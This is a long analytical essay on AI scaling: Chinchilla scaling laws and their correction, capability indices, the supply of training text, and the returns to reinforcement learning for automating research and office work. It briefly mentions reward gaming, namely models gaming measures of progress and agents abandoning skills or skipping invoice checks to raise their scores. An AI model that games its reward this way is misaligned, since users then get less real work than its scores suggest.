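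Reed's objection to simulated practice is harder to answer. He argues that nobody knows how customers will react to a new product until they react, so even a very intelligent AI couldn't generate that information by itself. He compares this to Twilight Imperium, a game that lasts about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning for each game, and his plans are usually useless within five minutes. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed go further and call synthetic data "a big mistake".

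But people can't predict these reactions either. A salesperson learns from customers, and an AI that learned as quickly could do the same. Reed is also arguing against superintelligence, and his examples, such as winning the presidency or designing drones for Ukraine, demand far more than most office jobs do. A budget report, for example, depends mainly on records and only occasionally on how someone will react.

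Reed doubts that automated researchers could even recognise a better learning algorithm without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Forethought's tests on unfamiliar software would provide some variety. But an algorithm could pass them all and still do badly where feedback arrives late or comes from a colleague who won't say what is wrong. Labs do have some work of this kind in-house, and Reed makes an exception for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work, where an AI company can be its own customer.

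### Whether poor learners can discover better learning

In December 2025, Patel called the indirect route "super implausible" and compared it to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. People have been looking for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and he didn't see how automated researchers without a child's basic learning abilities would find it.

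Inventors don't need to have the abilities they are building. DeepMind's researchers, for example, couldn't play Go as well as AlphaZero. The objection is more serious if research itself requires quick learning. A reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that it does, because researchers have to keep updating their taste as the field changes. Forethought's partial answer is that AI could compensate by checking its work constantly and thinking for much longer, while people kept doing the parts with the least data. This should work for small experiments, but less well for huge training runs, which a lab can't repeat many times.

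Patel has since changed his mind, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects labs to automate AI research soon. He points out that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without first learning to ask powerful questions or start new fields. He thinks persistence and broad knowledge will be worth even more in AI research than in mathematics, because AI labs mainly want techniques that work, while mathematicians want to understand why something is true.

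Patel (2026) still doesn't think present models can do most office work directly. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says that GPT-6 can't be his video editor, but he now expects narrow progress in AI research to produce the general abilities such jobs require. Cindy Wu objected to his essay, arguing that most of the work is defining measures of progress that models can't game. Patel suggested testing how fast a model masters a new video game, or whether one trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. The second test would be hard to game, but researchers would learn little from it until AI was already very good.

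Patel also paid for computing power for a study by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because machine learning researchers found better ways to filter it and generate synthetic text, which takes no expertise in other fields. Automated researchers could plausibly do that work. But the study covered only pretraining, and labs rely on outside experts much more for RL environments.

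### The September 2026 debate

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical obstacle might prevent superintelligence by 2036. Millidge, who runs technology at the AI developer Zyphra, said AI might master every benchmark and simulated environment and still fail in the real world. He thought this unlikely because RL already generalises to some extent. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said poor judgement and weak self-checking limit models. A model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times as productive.

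Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, questioned whether transformers trained with RL could find their own successor. He compared AI progress to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which continued only because engineers kept making separate breakthroughs. RL similarly arrived as the returns to pretraining were diminishing. If present methods can't find the next breakthrough, progress could level off however many copies of its AI a lab runs.

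In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of the debate, 张 reports that O'Neill distinguished between optimising a known target and open-ended science, where nobody can specify the target. His example was Alec Radford's decision at OpenAI to train models to predict the next token, when DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games. Schulman recalled an early intuition at OpenAI that this wouldn't work, because the interesting parts of text contribute so little to the loss that noise would drown them out. Automated researchers that excelled at lowering a loss might not have chosen next-token prediction. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) similarly expects AI to make experiments much easier without making models "dramatically different in nature".

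The indirect route may not need an advance that large. On-policy self-distillation is already a candidate for learning on the job, and automated researchers might only have to make it work. O'Neill said that after hundreds of small updates, models trained this way start to lose older skills. RL preserves those skills better but adds little new knowledge. Researchers can measure both problems, so fixing them is closer to optimising a known target than to open-ended science.

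Patel also asked when AI would be able to work remotely as a white-collar employee, handling complex month-long projects with colleagues. Schulman said a version with uneven abilities was about a year away. O'Neill said about a year where software has good interfaces for programs and two years where the AI has to use a browser. Millidge said three years. Schulman and Millidge said AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive in two years, while O'Neill said it would take five to ten.

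Only Millidge therefore expected the boost to research to come first. O'Neill considered automating AI research practically the same as surpassing experts at all intellectual work, because so many tasks require continual learning and using very long contexts. If he is right, AI research will be among the last kinds of knowledge work to be automated, so automating it first won't be a shortcut to automating the rest.

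## What more pretraining compute buys

The case that current methods are enough assumes that larger training runs will keep producing better models. A model's loss, its error at predicting text, falls predictably as compute grows. It is less clear whether a lower loss makes a model better at office work, or how much of the progress since 2019 came from compute.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, showed that loss falls predictably as developers add weights, text and compute, and that this trend holds over many orders of magnitude. They also concluded that the number of weights should grow much faster than the amount of text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that this conclusion led developers to train early language models, including GPT-3, on too little text.

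Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found that a lab that doubles the size of its model should also double the amount of training text. They used this result to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. Other researchers later traced the disagreement with Kaplan to choices that affect small models most, such as which weights to count and whether to retune the training settings for each model size.

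Hoffmann's group summarised their runs in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second and third terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite text. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

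The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla they give

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training compute is proportional to N × D. To spend ten times as much and split the increase evenly, a lab would multiply both by √10, or about 3.16, giving 221 billion weights and 4.4 trillion tokens. The loss would then be

1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.07. This means the geometric average of the probability the model gives to the actual next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. Another tenfold increase would lower the loss by only about 0.05.

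These constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data on 240 of Hoffmann's runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. They got

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann's group averaged the errors of their fit instead of adding them up, which caused the fitting program to stop too early. They also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the text penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. Their implausibly narrow margins of error were one sign of a problem. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

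The correction didn't change the practical advice. The faulty formula implied about 70 tokens per weight, but the corrected one implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's group actually used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice holds up when researchers vary the original analysis. But the correction lowered the estimate of how much further the loss could fall. Under the published constants, Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 above the floor E. Under the corrected ones, its loss was 1.97, only 0.16 above the floor, and ten times the compute would lower it by 0.05 instead of 0.07.

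Loss also falls less automatically than the formula suggests, because it depends on tuning settings such as the learning rate. Lourie and colleagues varied these settings while trying to fit a scaling law to models with 4 million to 34 million weights. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each scale, they found no law. With 64 it was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models need less careful tuning, because more of the possible settings work nearly as well as the best ones. This tuning is ordinary engineering, so the looser version of the claim about present methods allows it. Even after careful tuning, small errors in the fit grow when researchers extend it to much larger models.

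### Small improvements and sudden abilities

The loss is an average over every token. In a page of commentary on October's budget, most tokens are routine, and only a few state which department overspent and why. If a model's loss falls by 0.07, the formula doesn't show whether the model got better at the phrasing, at the explanation or at something unrelated to budgets.

If the improvement does affect the steps of a long task, a small gain can make the model much more likely to finish it. In another 20-step task where the model can't correct its mistakes, it completes the whole task 1% of the time at 80% accuracy per step, 12% at 90%, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. Someone who tracked only finished tasks would see almost no progress for a long time and then a rapid rise, even if accuracy per step had been improving steadily.

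This arithmetic helps explain a dispute over whether models gain some abilities suddenly as they grow. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the word "emergent" for abilities on which models below a certain size did about as well as guessing, while larger ones did much better. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps could come from how researchers scored the tasks. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can hide steady progress, and the jump often disappears when the scoring gives partial credit.

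Both sides were partly right. Better measures smooth out some of the jumps, but others remain whatever measure researchers use. Some abilities also seem to appear once the loss falls below a threshold. For office work, the dispute matters mainly because it shows how forecasts can go wrong. An AI that completes 1% of budget reports may be much closer to completing most of them than it seems. To judge this, a forecaster needs to know how well the AI does each step, and few people have measured office projects that way.

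Better average performance may also be worth less to an employer than it seems. Econlib describes a January 2026 model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which scaling makes AI better on average but leaves errors that users can't foresee. A legal assistant might trust an AI that reviews 95% of contracts well, then miss its confident mistake on a routine clause. Gans's model is theoretical, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. But if nobody can tell which contracts the AI got wrong, somebody has to check them all, and raising accuracy from 95% to 99% may save little checking time.

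### Predicting scores before training

A lab wants to know how well a large model will do on particular tests before paying to train it. One method predicts the model's loss from its training compute, and then its test score from the loss. This can work because models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more text. Lourie and colleagues rely on this pattern in their 2026 study, but it holds only among models trained on the same data.

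A model's task scores don't always improve predictably as its loss falls. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement with lower loss. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend.

Small changes in the experiment could also change the result. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Which of two training datasets looked better could depend on whether loss was measured on web pages or code. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better methods might overcome these problems, just as researchers learned to train neural networks reliably after years of difficulty.

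Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got better results by leaving out the loss and predicting scores directly from compute. Their formula is

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the share of answers the model gets right, adjusted for guessing, and C is training compute. A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of two percentage points. The largest average error, on school mathematics problems, was 5.6 points.

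This is good evidence that scores on familiar tests can be predictable over a small increase in compute, though 6.7-fold is less than the tenfold step in the Chinchilla example. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted the formula without runs that scored within five points of chance, because those results were noisy. Their method therefore can't predict when a model will begin to succeed at something that smaller models can't do at all.

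OpenAI made a longer forecast for GPT-4, predicting its average performance on a set of programming problems from runs that used as little as a thousandth of the compute. Performance on individual problems didn't always improve with scale, even though the average did. An employer with one particular use for AI therefore can't rely as much on a forecast of the average.

Predictions also improve when researchers measure the probability a model gives to the correct answer, instead of only whether it chooses that answer. In a small model, this probability may rise even if the model never answers correctly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier project, DataDecide, that compared 25 collections of training text in this way. For several well-known benchmarks, results were more than 80% predictable from models that used 0.01% of the target compute.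 *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) likewise found smoother trends in probability-based measures than in accuracy. But DataDecide was designed to choose between datasets, which is easier than forecasting whether the final model will be good enough for a job.

Performance may be less predictable in specialised fields than on general tests. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that scaling up chemistry language models reliably lowered their loss, but performance on particular tasks varied widely. The paper recommends testing models on a small sample of the intended task, which would also be wise for a company that wants an AI to prepare its accounts.

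### General capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, which gives a smoother measure of progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since.

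The faster trend has held up in one small test. Epoch AI fitted it to data as of 1 September 2026, when Claude Fable 5 held the record with 162.5. The trend line put the September record at 165 to 166. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra, which Lee reports scored 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The line gives 170 for 1 January 2027, and Epoch AI is 90% confident that a record model released then would score between 166 and 176.

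Extending the older trend would have given a much worse forecast of only about 145 by September 2026. That is 21 points too low, an error larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. An index can follow a predictable trend for years and then depart from it when labs adopt a new kind of training.

The faster progress is also weak evidence about the effect of more pretraining compute, because it began as labs used more reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, but those three were concentrated in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about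 a year of data from before reasoning models and might have missed a change in pace.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a more basic objection, that an index has no natural unit. The size of a point depends on the statistical model behind the index, so going from 130 to 150 may not be the same improvement as going from 150 to 170. Labs might also have trained their models for the kinds of tests used by all the measures that showed faster progress in 2024, which would make the agreement between those measures weaker evidence of a general improvement.

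A single number also hides differences between fields. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A model at the top of the index can still fall short at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

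### Compute, algorithms or data

Models have improved because labs used more compute and because of software progress, which lets a newer model match an older one with less training compute. If reaching last year's score now takes a third of the compute, software progress over the year was threefold.

Nobody knows the rate of software progress precisely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates for pretraining whose margins of error run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess, counting all stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The rate is hard to measure because labs often keep their training compute secret and models master most benchmarks too quickly for researchers to follow progress over many years. Some estimates also assume that every lab's software is equally good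 at any given time. One critic calculated that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

A rate of tenfold a year also looks too high given the changes researchers can identify. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times as efficient. Its network has some new features, but the basic design is similar.

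In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the missing progress came from better data. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has nearly the same design and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions like those in benchmarks. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have spent years preparing them for one exam. The child does very well on it without having more natural ability, and may know less about everything else.

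Millidge offered this as an informed opinion and proposed testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the amount of compute fixed. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the study that Patel paid for, did something similar. It took model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on each combination, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

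Switching from 2019 text to 2025 text was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute. Switching from the 2019 recipe, GPT-2, to the 2025 one, OLMo-2, was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase. Because such gains multiply, they are best compared on a log scale, where data accounts for about two thirds of the total. But the two gains overlapped. Multiplying them gives a 44-fold improvement, while the study measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years.

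This supports Millidge's claim about data but not his emphasis on expensive experts. The 2025 collection came from a much broader scrape of the web than the 2019 one, and a program selected the pages most likely to improve a model. The study didn't examine text written by experts or by other models.

Its results may not apply to large models. The biggest runs used 10^19 operations, about 59,000 times fewer than Chinchilla. A small model can't store much, so it benefits more from careful selection, while a large one may learn more from a bigger collection of lower average quality. The results also depended on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, patents and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the 2019 web pages, probably because the tests used ordinary English prose. An AI that has to read contracts might benefit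 more from the Pile.

Another explanation for fast software progress is that a few old ideas became more valuable as compute grew. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. Epoch AI reports from this study that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23, the total gain over the LSTM would be more than 20,000-fold.

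*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the gains it reconstructed at 2023 levels of compute, measured in logarithms, to two changes: the move to the transformer and the move from Kaplan's balance of model size and training data to Hoffmann's. A summary of the work, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, puts the combined gain from most of the other innovations tested at less than tenfold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that a single improvement keeps delivering larger gains as compute grows, and that an observer may mistake these gains for a series of new discoveries.

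The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, so the figure for 10^23 extrapolates the trend by five orders of magnitude. The study also didn't measure gains from better data, and the comparison of datasets was too small to capture most gains that depend on scale, so neither rules out the other's explanation. Epoch AI thinks both matter, and notes that models had recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little. Better data explains that improvement more easily than algorithms that need more compute to help.

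A comparison based on efficiency also leaves out the work model designers do to make large training runs possible, such as keeping a run stable or preventing a chip from running out of memory. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of long contexts. Beyond a fairly short length, the original transformer needed so much memory that the chips would have been idle nearly all the time. A 2019 technique reduced the memory needed but lowered quality somewhat, and later versions recovered most of the loss. These techniques appear to have almost no benefit in a small experiment with short contexts.

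In his strict version of the claim, Douglas supposes that progress in algorithms stalls. If the transformer's advantage keeps growing with scale, labs could still benefit almost automatically by buying more compute, as long as they had enough text to train on. If most progress comes from data, labs could continue by collecting and filtering more of it, but their gains would depend on how far filtering and synthetic text can replace expert work.

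### The supply of text

Under the scaling formula, extra compute lowers the loss less if the amount of training text stops growing. Suppose a lab has ten times Chinchilla's compute but still only 1.4 trillion tokens, so it spends the whole increase on a larger model. With the published constants, the loss falls to 1.89, compared with 1.86 if the lab could also add text. Even an infinitely large model couldn't get below 1.85 without more text.

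In 2024, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes poor-quality text and allows for training on the rest more than once. At Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, that much text would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion weights, using about 46,000 times Chinchilla's training compute. The model's loss would be about 1.74, close to the published floor of 1.69.

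Labs use text faster than this because they train smaller models on more tokens per weight than Hoffmann's ratio. Smaller models are cheaper to run, which matters when millions of people use them and when they have to make many attempts during reinforcement learning. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* puts the ratio for leading models at up to 100 times Hoffmann's. At that upper figure, 2,000 tokens per weight, a model with only 150 billion weights would use all 300 trillion tokens.

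In 2024, Besiroglu and his co-authors expected labs to run out of public text between 2026 and 2032, according to PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out*. Patel estimates that leading models already train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so the largest runs may be close to using all the public text. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, "more than 10 trillion", is too vague to show whether they are. Labs also have private text that these estimates leave out.

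They can reuse text by training on it several times or having another model paraphrase it. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much this helps. They replaced D in the scaling formula with

D + η × D′

where D is the amount of fresh text, D′ is the amount of repeated or paraphrased text, and η is the value of a reused token compared with a fresh one. If η is 1, a reused token is as good as new, and if it is 0, it adds nothing.

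The researchers trained models with 14 million to 600 million weights and found that η falls as a lab reuses more text, as models get larger, and as the original text becomes more plentiful. Past a certain point, extra repetition adds almost nothing. If their fitted formula held for a model like Chinchilla, repeating its 1.4 trillion tokens any number of times would be worth at most about 0.8 trillion fresh tokens. This estimate is rough because Chinchilla is more than 100 times larger than any model they trained.

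Paraphrasing helped the smallest models more than repetition did, but Qin and colleagues predict that it would be ineffective for models with at least 7 billion weights. Leading models have far more. Earlier studies, which they summarise, found large benefits from paraphrasing. In one, rephrasing web pages made pretraining about three times as fast, and in another, a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made it five to ten times as fast. These findings may not conflict with the prediction, because the earlier studies measured how quickly a model improves, whereas Qin and colleagues also asked how far it can improve on a fixed amount of original text. Paraphrases might speed up training a lot without much increasing the total improvement possible from that text.

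The result doesn't cover every kind of synthetic text. The model that wrote the paraphrases had only 1.7 billion weights, and it turned documents into formats such as tables and lists of questions. A leading model could add worked solutions or explanations that the original documents lack.

Labs find synthetic text useful, since OpenAI lists it among GPT-6 Astra's training data, but it is still unclear how far it can make up for a shortage of human writing in the largest models. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* does not test this, but warns that if the benefit is small, the main source of pretraining progress will stall, because filtering can improve a fixed body of text only so much.

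## What more reinforcement learning buys

Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't run short of text as pretraining does, because the model generates its own training material by attempting tasks. It also accounts for much of the recent progress. Kourabi and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from RL and other training after pretraining. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. Present methods will be enough only if further increases in RL compute keep improving the models.

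### One training step

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical set-up, in which the model attempts 48 mathematics problems 16 times each before every update. As usual in RLVR, the update favours attempts that score above the average for their problem. A common version of the algorithm also divides each attempt's distance from the average by the standard deviation of that problem's scores. If four of the 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, its weight is +3.87, so rare successes count for more.

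The algorithm gives every token in an attempt the same weight and limits how much one training step can change the model. If a model writes 10,000 tokens and gets the right answer, the line where it found the method gets the same credit as a line where it repeated the question. Useful lines stand out only over many attempts, because they turn up more often in the successful ones.

### How much one mark can teach

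The philosopher Toby Ord compares the information available from RL and pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. If a model passes a task with probability p, a pass-or-fail mark carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when the model passes half the time, and only 0.08 bits when it passes 1% of the time, because failure is then no surprise. In pretraining, Ord estimates, each token offers the model about 3 bits for most of the run. A 10,000-token attempt at a mathematics problem therefore yields at most 1 bit, while 10,000 tokens of ordinary text would yield about 30,000. An agent working on a long programming task might write a million tokens before it gets its one mark.

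If the agent preparing the budget report reads eleven emails, corrects the ledger and drafts a commentary, it can't tell from a single "fail" whether it misread an email or added up wrongly. A rubric with 20 criteria would give it more information.

Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that much of the information in text is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Millidge gives this point more weight in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He had once accepted the information argument, but found it hard to reconcile with results because RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which is practically impossible in pretraining.

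Millidge's explanation is that the few bits from RL are all about the task, while most bits from pretraining are about something else. Developers can train a model to imitate its own successful attempts, which provides a signal at every token. Millidge says this works less well than RL, though it would work far better if the number of bits were what mattered.

He still thinks the shortage of information limits what RL can do. RL can make a small, precise change to a model that is already good, but it couldn't teach a model language from scratch, so labs increasingly use mid-training to show a model examples of agents at work before RL begins. An agent that already knows bookkeeping might learn to recheck its totals from a few thousand grades, but it would learn very little tax law that way.

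### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) on finding out whether RL gains are predictable. They fitted this curve to their runs:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after RL with compute C, and R₀ is the share before RL. A is the ceiling, the success rate the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. The curve is S-shaped when compute is on a logarithmic scale, and B sets how steeply it rises.

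In the study's largest run, a model with 8 billion weights was trained for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results from the rest. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours gave a good forecast up to 45,000. RL can therefore be predictable in the same way as pretraining, but these forecasts extended to only two to three times the GPU-hours used to fit them. They also predicted performance on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the same collection as the training problems.

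The ceiling depends on the training setup as well as the model. In one comparison, computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling, and so did using more problems per step. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a lab that relied on short runs could choose the wrong method.

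Amodei is more optimistic. The regular improvement he described to Patel is a straight line when training is plotted on a logarithmic scale. In the middle of a run, that line is hard to tell apart from the S-curve. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its midpoint of 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. The table compares its S-curve with a straight line that touches the curve at the midpoint.

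| GPU-hours | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | 30% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 3,000 | 50% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 86% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 109% |

The two differ by at most about one percentage point over a ninefold range of compute. At 100 times the midpoint compute, they differ by 26 points, and the straight line eventually passes 100%, which is impossible.

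Amodei could still be right about progress from one model to the next. Khatri's curve describes one model trained on one set of problems. When its gains level off, a lab can start a new curve with a better pretrained model or harder problems. A series of S-curves can add up to a roughly straight line, but only if the lab keeps finding ways to start new ones.

### How pretraining affects the returns

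Khatri's formula doesn't show how the returns to RL depend on pretraining. Testing this on leading models would be extremely expensive, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied it in chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained small language models on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then trained them on puzzles with RL. A model earned a reward only if it got every move in the solution right.

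From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they derived a joint law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of weights, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is the RL compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term gives the success rate at the reference amount, which is higher when the pretraining loss is lower. The second term gives the improvement from each tenfold increase in RL compute, which is larger for models pretrained on more tokens. The law is a straight line because Shen and colleagues deliberately approximated the middle of an S-curve. Most of their runs were too short to show where the success rate would level off.

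Models with lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher after RL. Starting RL early on a weak model was a poor use of compute, but the best share of compute for RL grew with the total budget, rising from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights. A language model with a billion weights showed a similar pattern when trained on mathematics. If this holds for much larger models, a shortage of pretraining text would also reduce what labs get from RL, so they couldn't simply make up for the shortage with more RL.

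Forecasts further ahead have had mixed results. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) examined agents in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, rather than language models. The agents' raw scores were hard to extrapolate, so the researchers gave each agent a chess-style rating based on how often it outscored other agents on the same levels, and fitted a straight line to the ratings.

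At ten times the compute used for the fit, the forecasts were quite accurate. An agent as good as predicted would have beaten the real one about 56% of the time in Starpilot and about 44% in Craftax; a perfect forecast would give 50%. At a hundred times the compute, the forecasts were too optimistic in both games, and the predicted agent would have won about 61% of the time. The ratings may have been starting to level off, but two games are too few to tell.

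In Craftax, a smaller model also briefly did better than a larger one as compute grew. The researchers think this happened because agents stopped fighting enemies once they learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more. Dropping one skill for another takes less capacity than keeping both. The researchers doubt that a single law holds for every RL environment. An office agent might likewise stop querying odd invoices if it found a quicker way to raise its score, and a forecast based on its earlier progress would not predict that.

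### Ord's 10,000-fold estimate

Ord thinks RL gives much poorer returns than these curves suggest. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much compute when it answers.

The estimate comes mainly from two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but each seems to cover about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more compute for answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. RL's line is roughly half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL would take about four tenfold increases in compute instead of two.

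Strictly, those readings give a factor of about 4,000. But Ord also looked at OpenAI's training curve for o3, which rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, and that fits the rounder figure.

Ord argues that this was a good deal only because labs started with so little RL. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL adds 9% to the total training cost. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025, he thought labs were close to that point.

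He also argues that RL helps mostly by teaching models to use longer reasoning well. In an early example he examined, the reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens as its predecessor, and the extra tokens contributed more to the gain than the improvement at a fixed length did. Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every task, which weakens the argument that labs can pay once to train a model and then copy it cheaply.

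Scarce information alone doesn't explain RL's shallow slope, because needing 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining at every stage would shift the curve to the right without changing its slope. A reader pointed this out to Ord and suggested that answers getting longer during training could explain part of the difference. When DeepSeek trained R1, the length of its answers grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. Labs could make the slope steeper by keeping answers shorter, although harder tasks often need long ones.

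Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord infers a lot from a few points on charts with missing numbers, and that RL methods have probably improved since. In Khatri's experiments, the best recipe's curve was more than twice as steep as that of a common older algorithm, though with much less compute than OpenAI used. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of training costs.

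The other reply is that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost was still only about a third of o4-mini's. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold each year. It warns that this estimate may make small models look better than they are, since they tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

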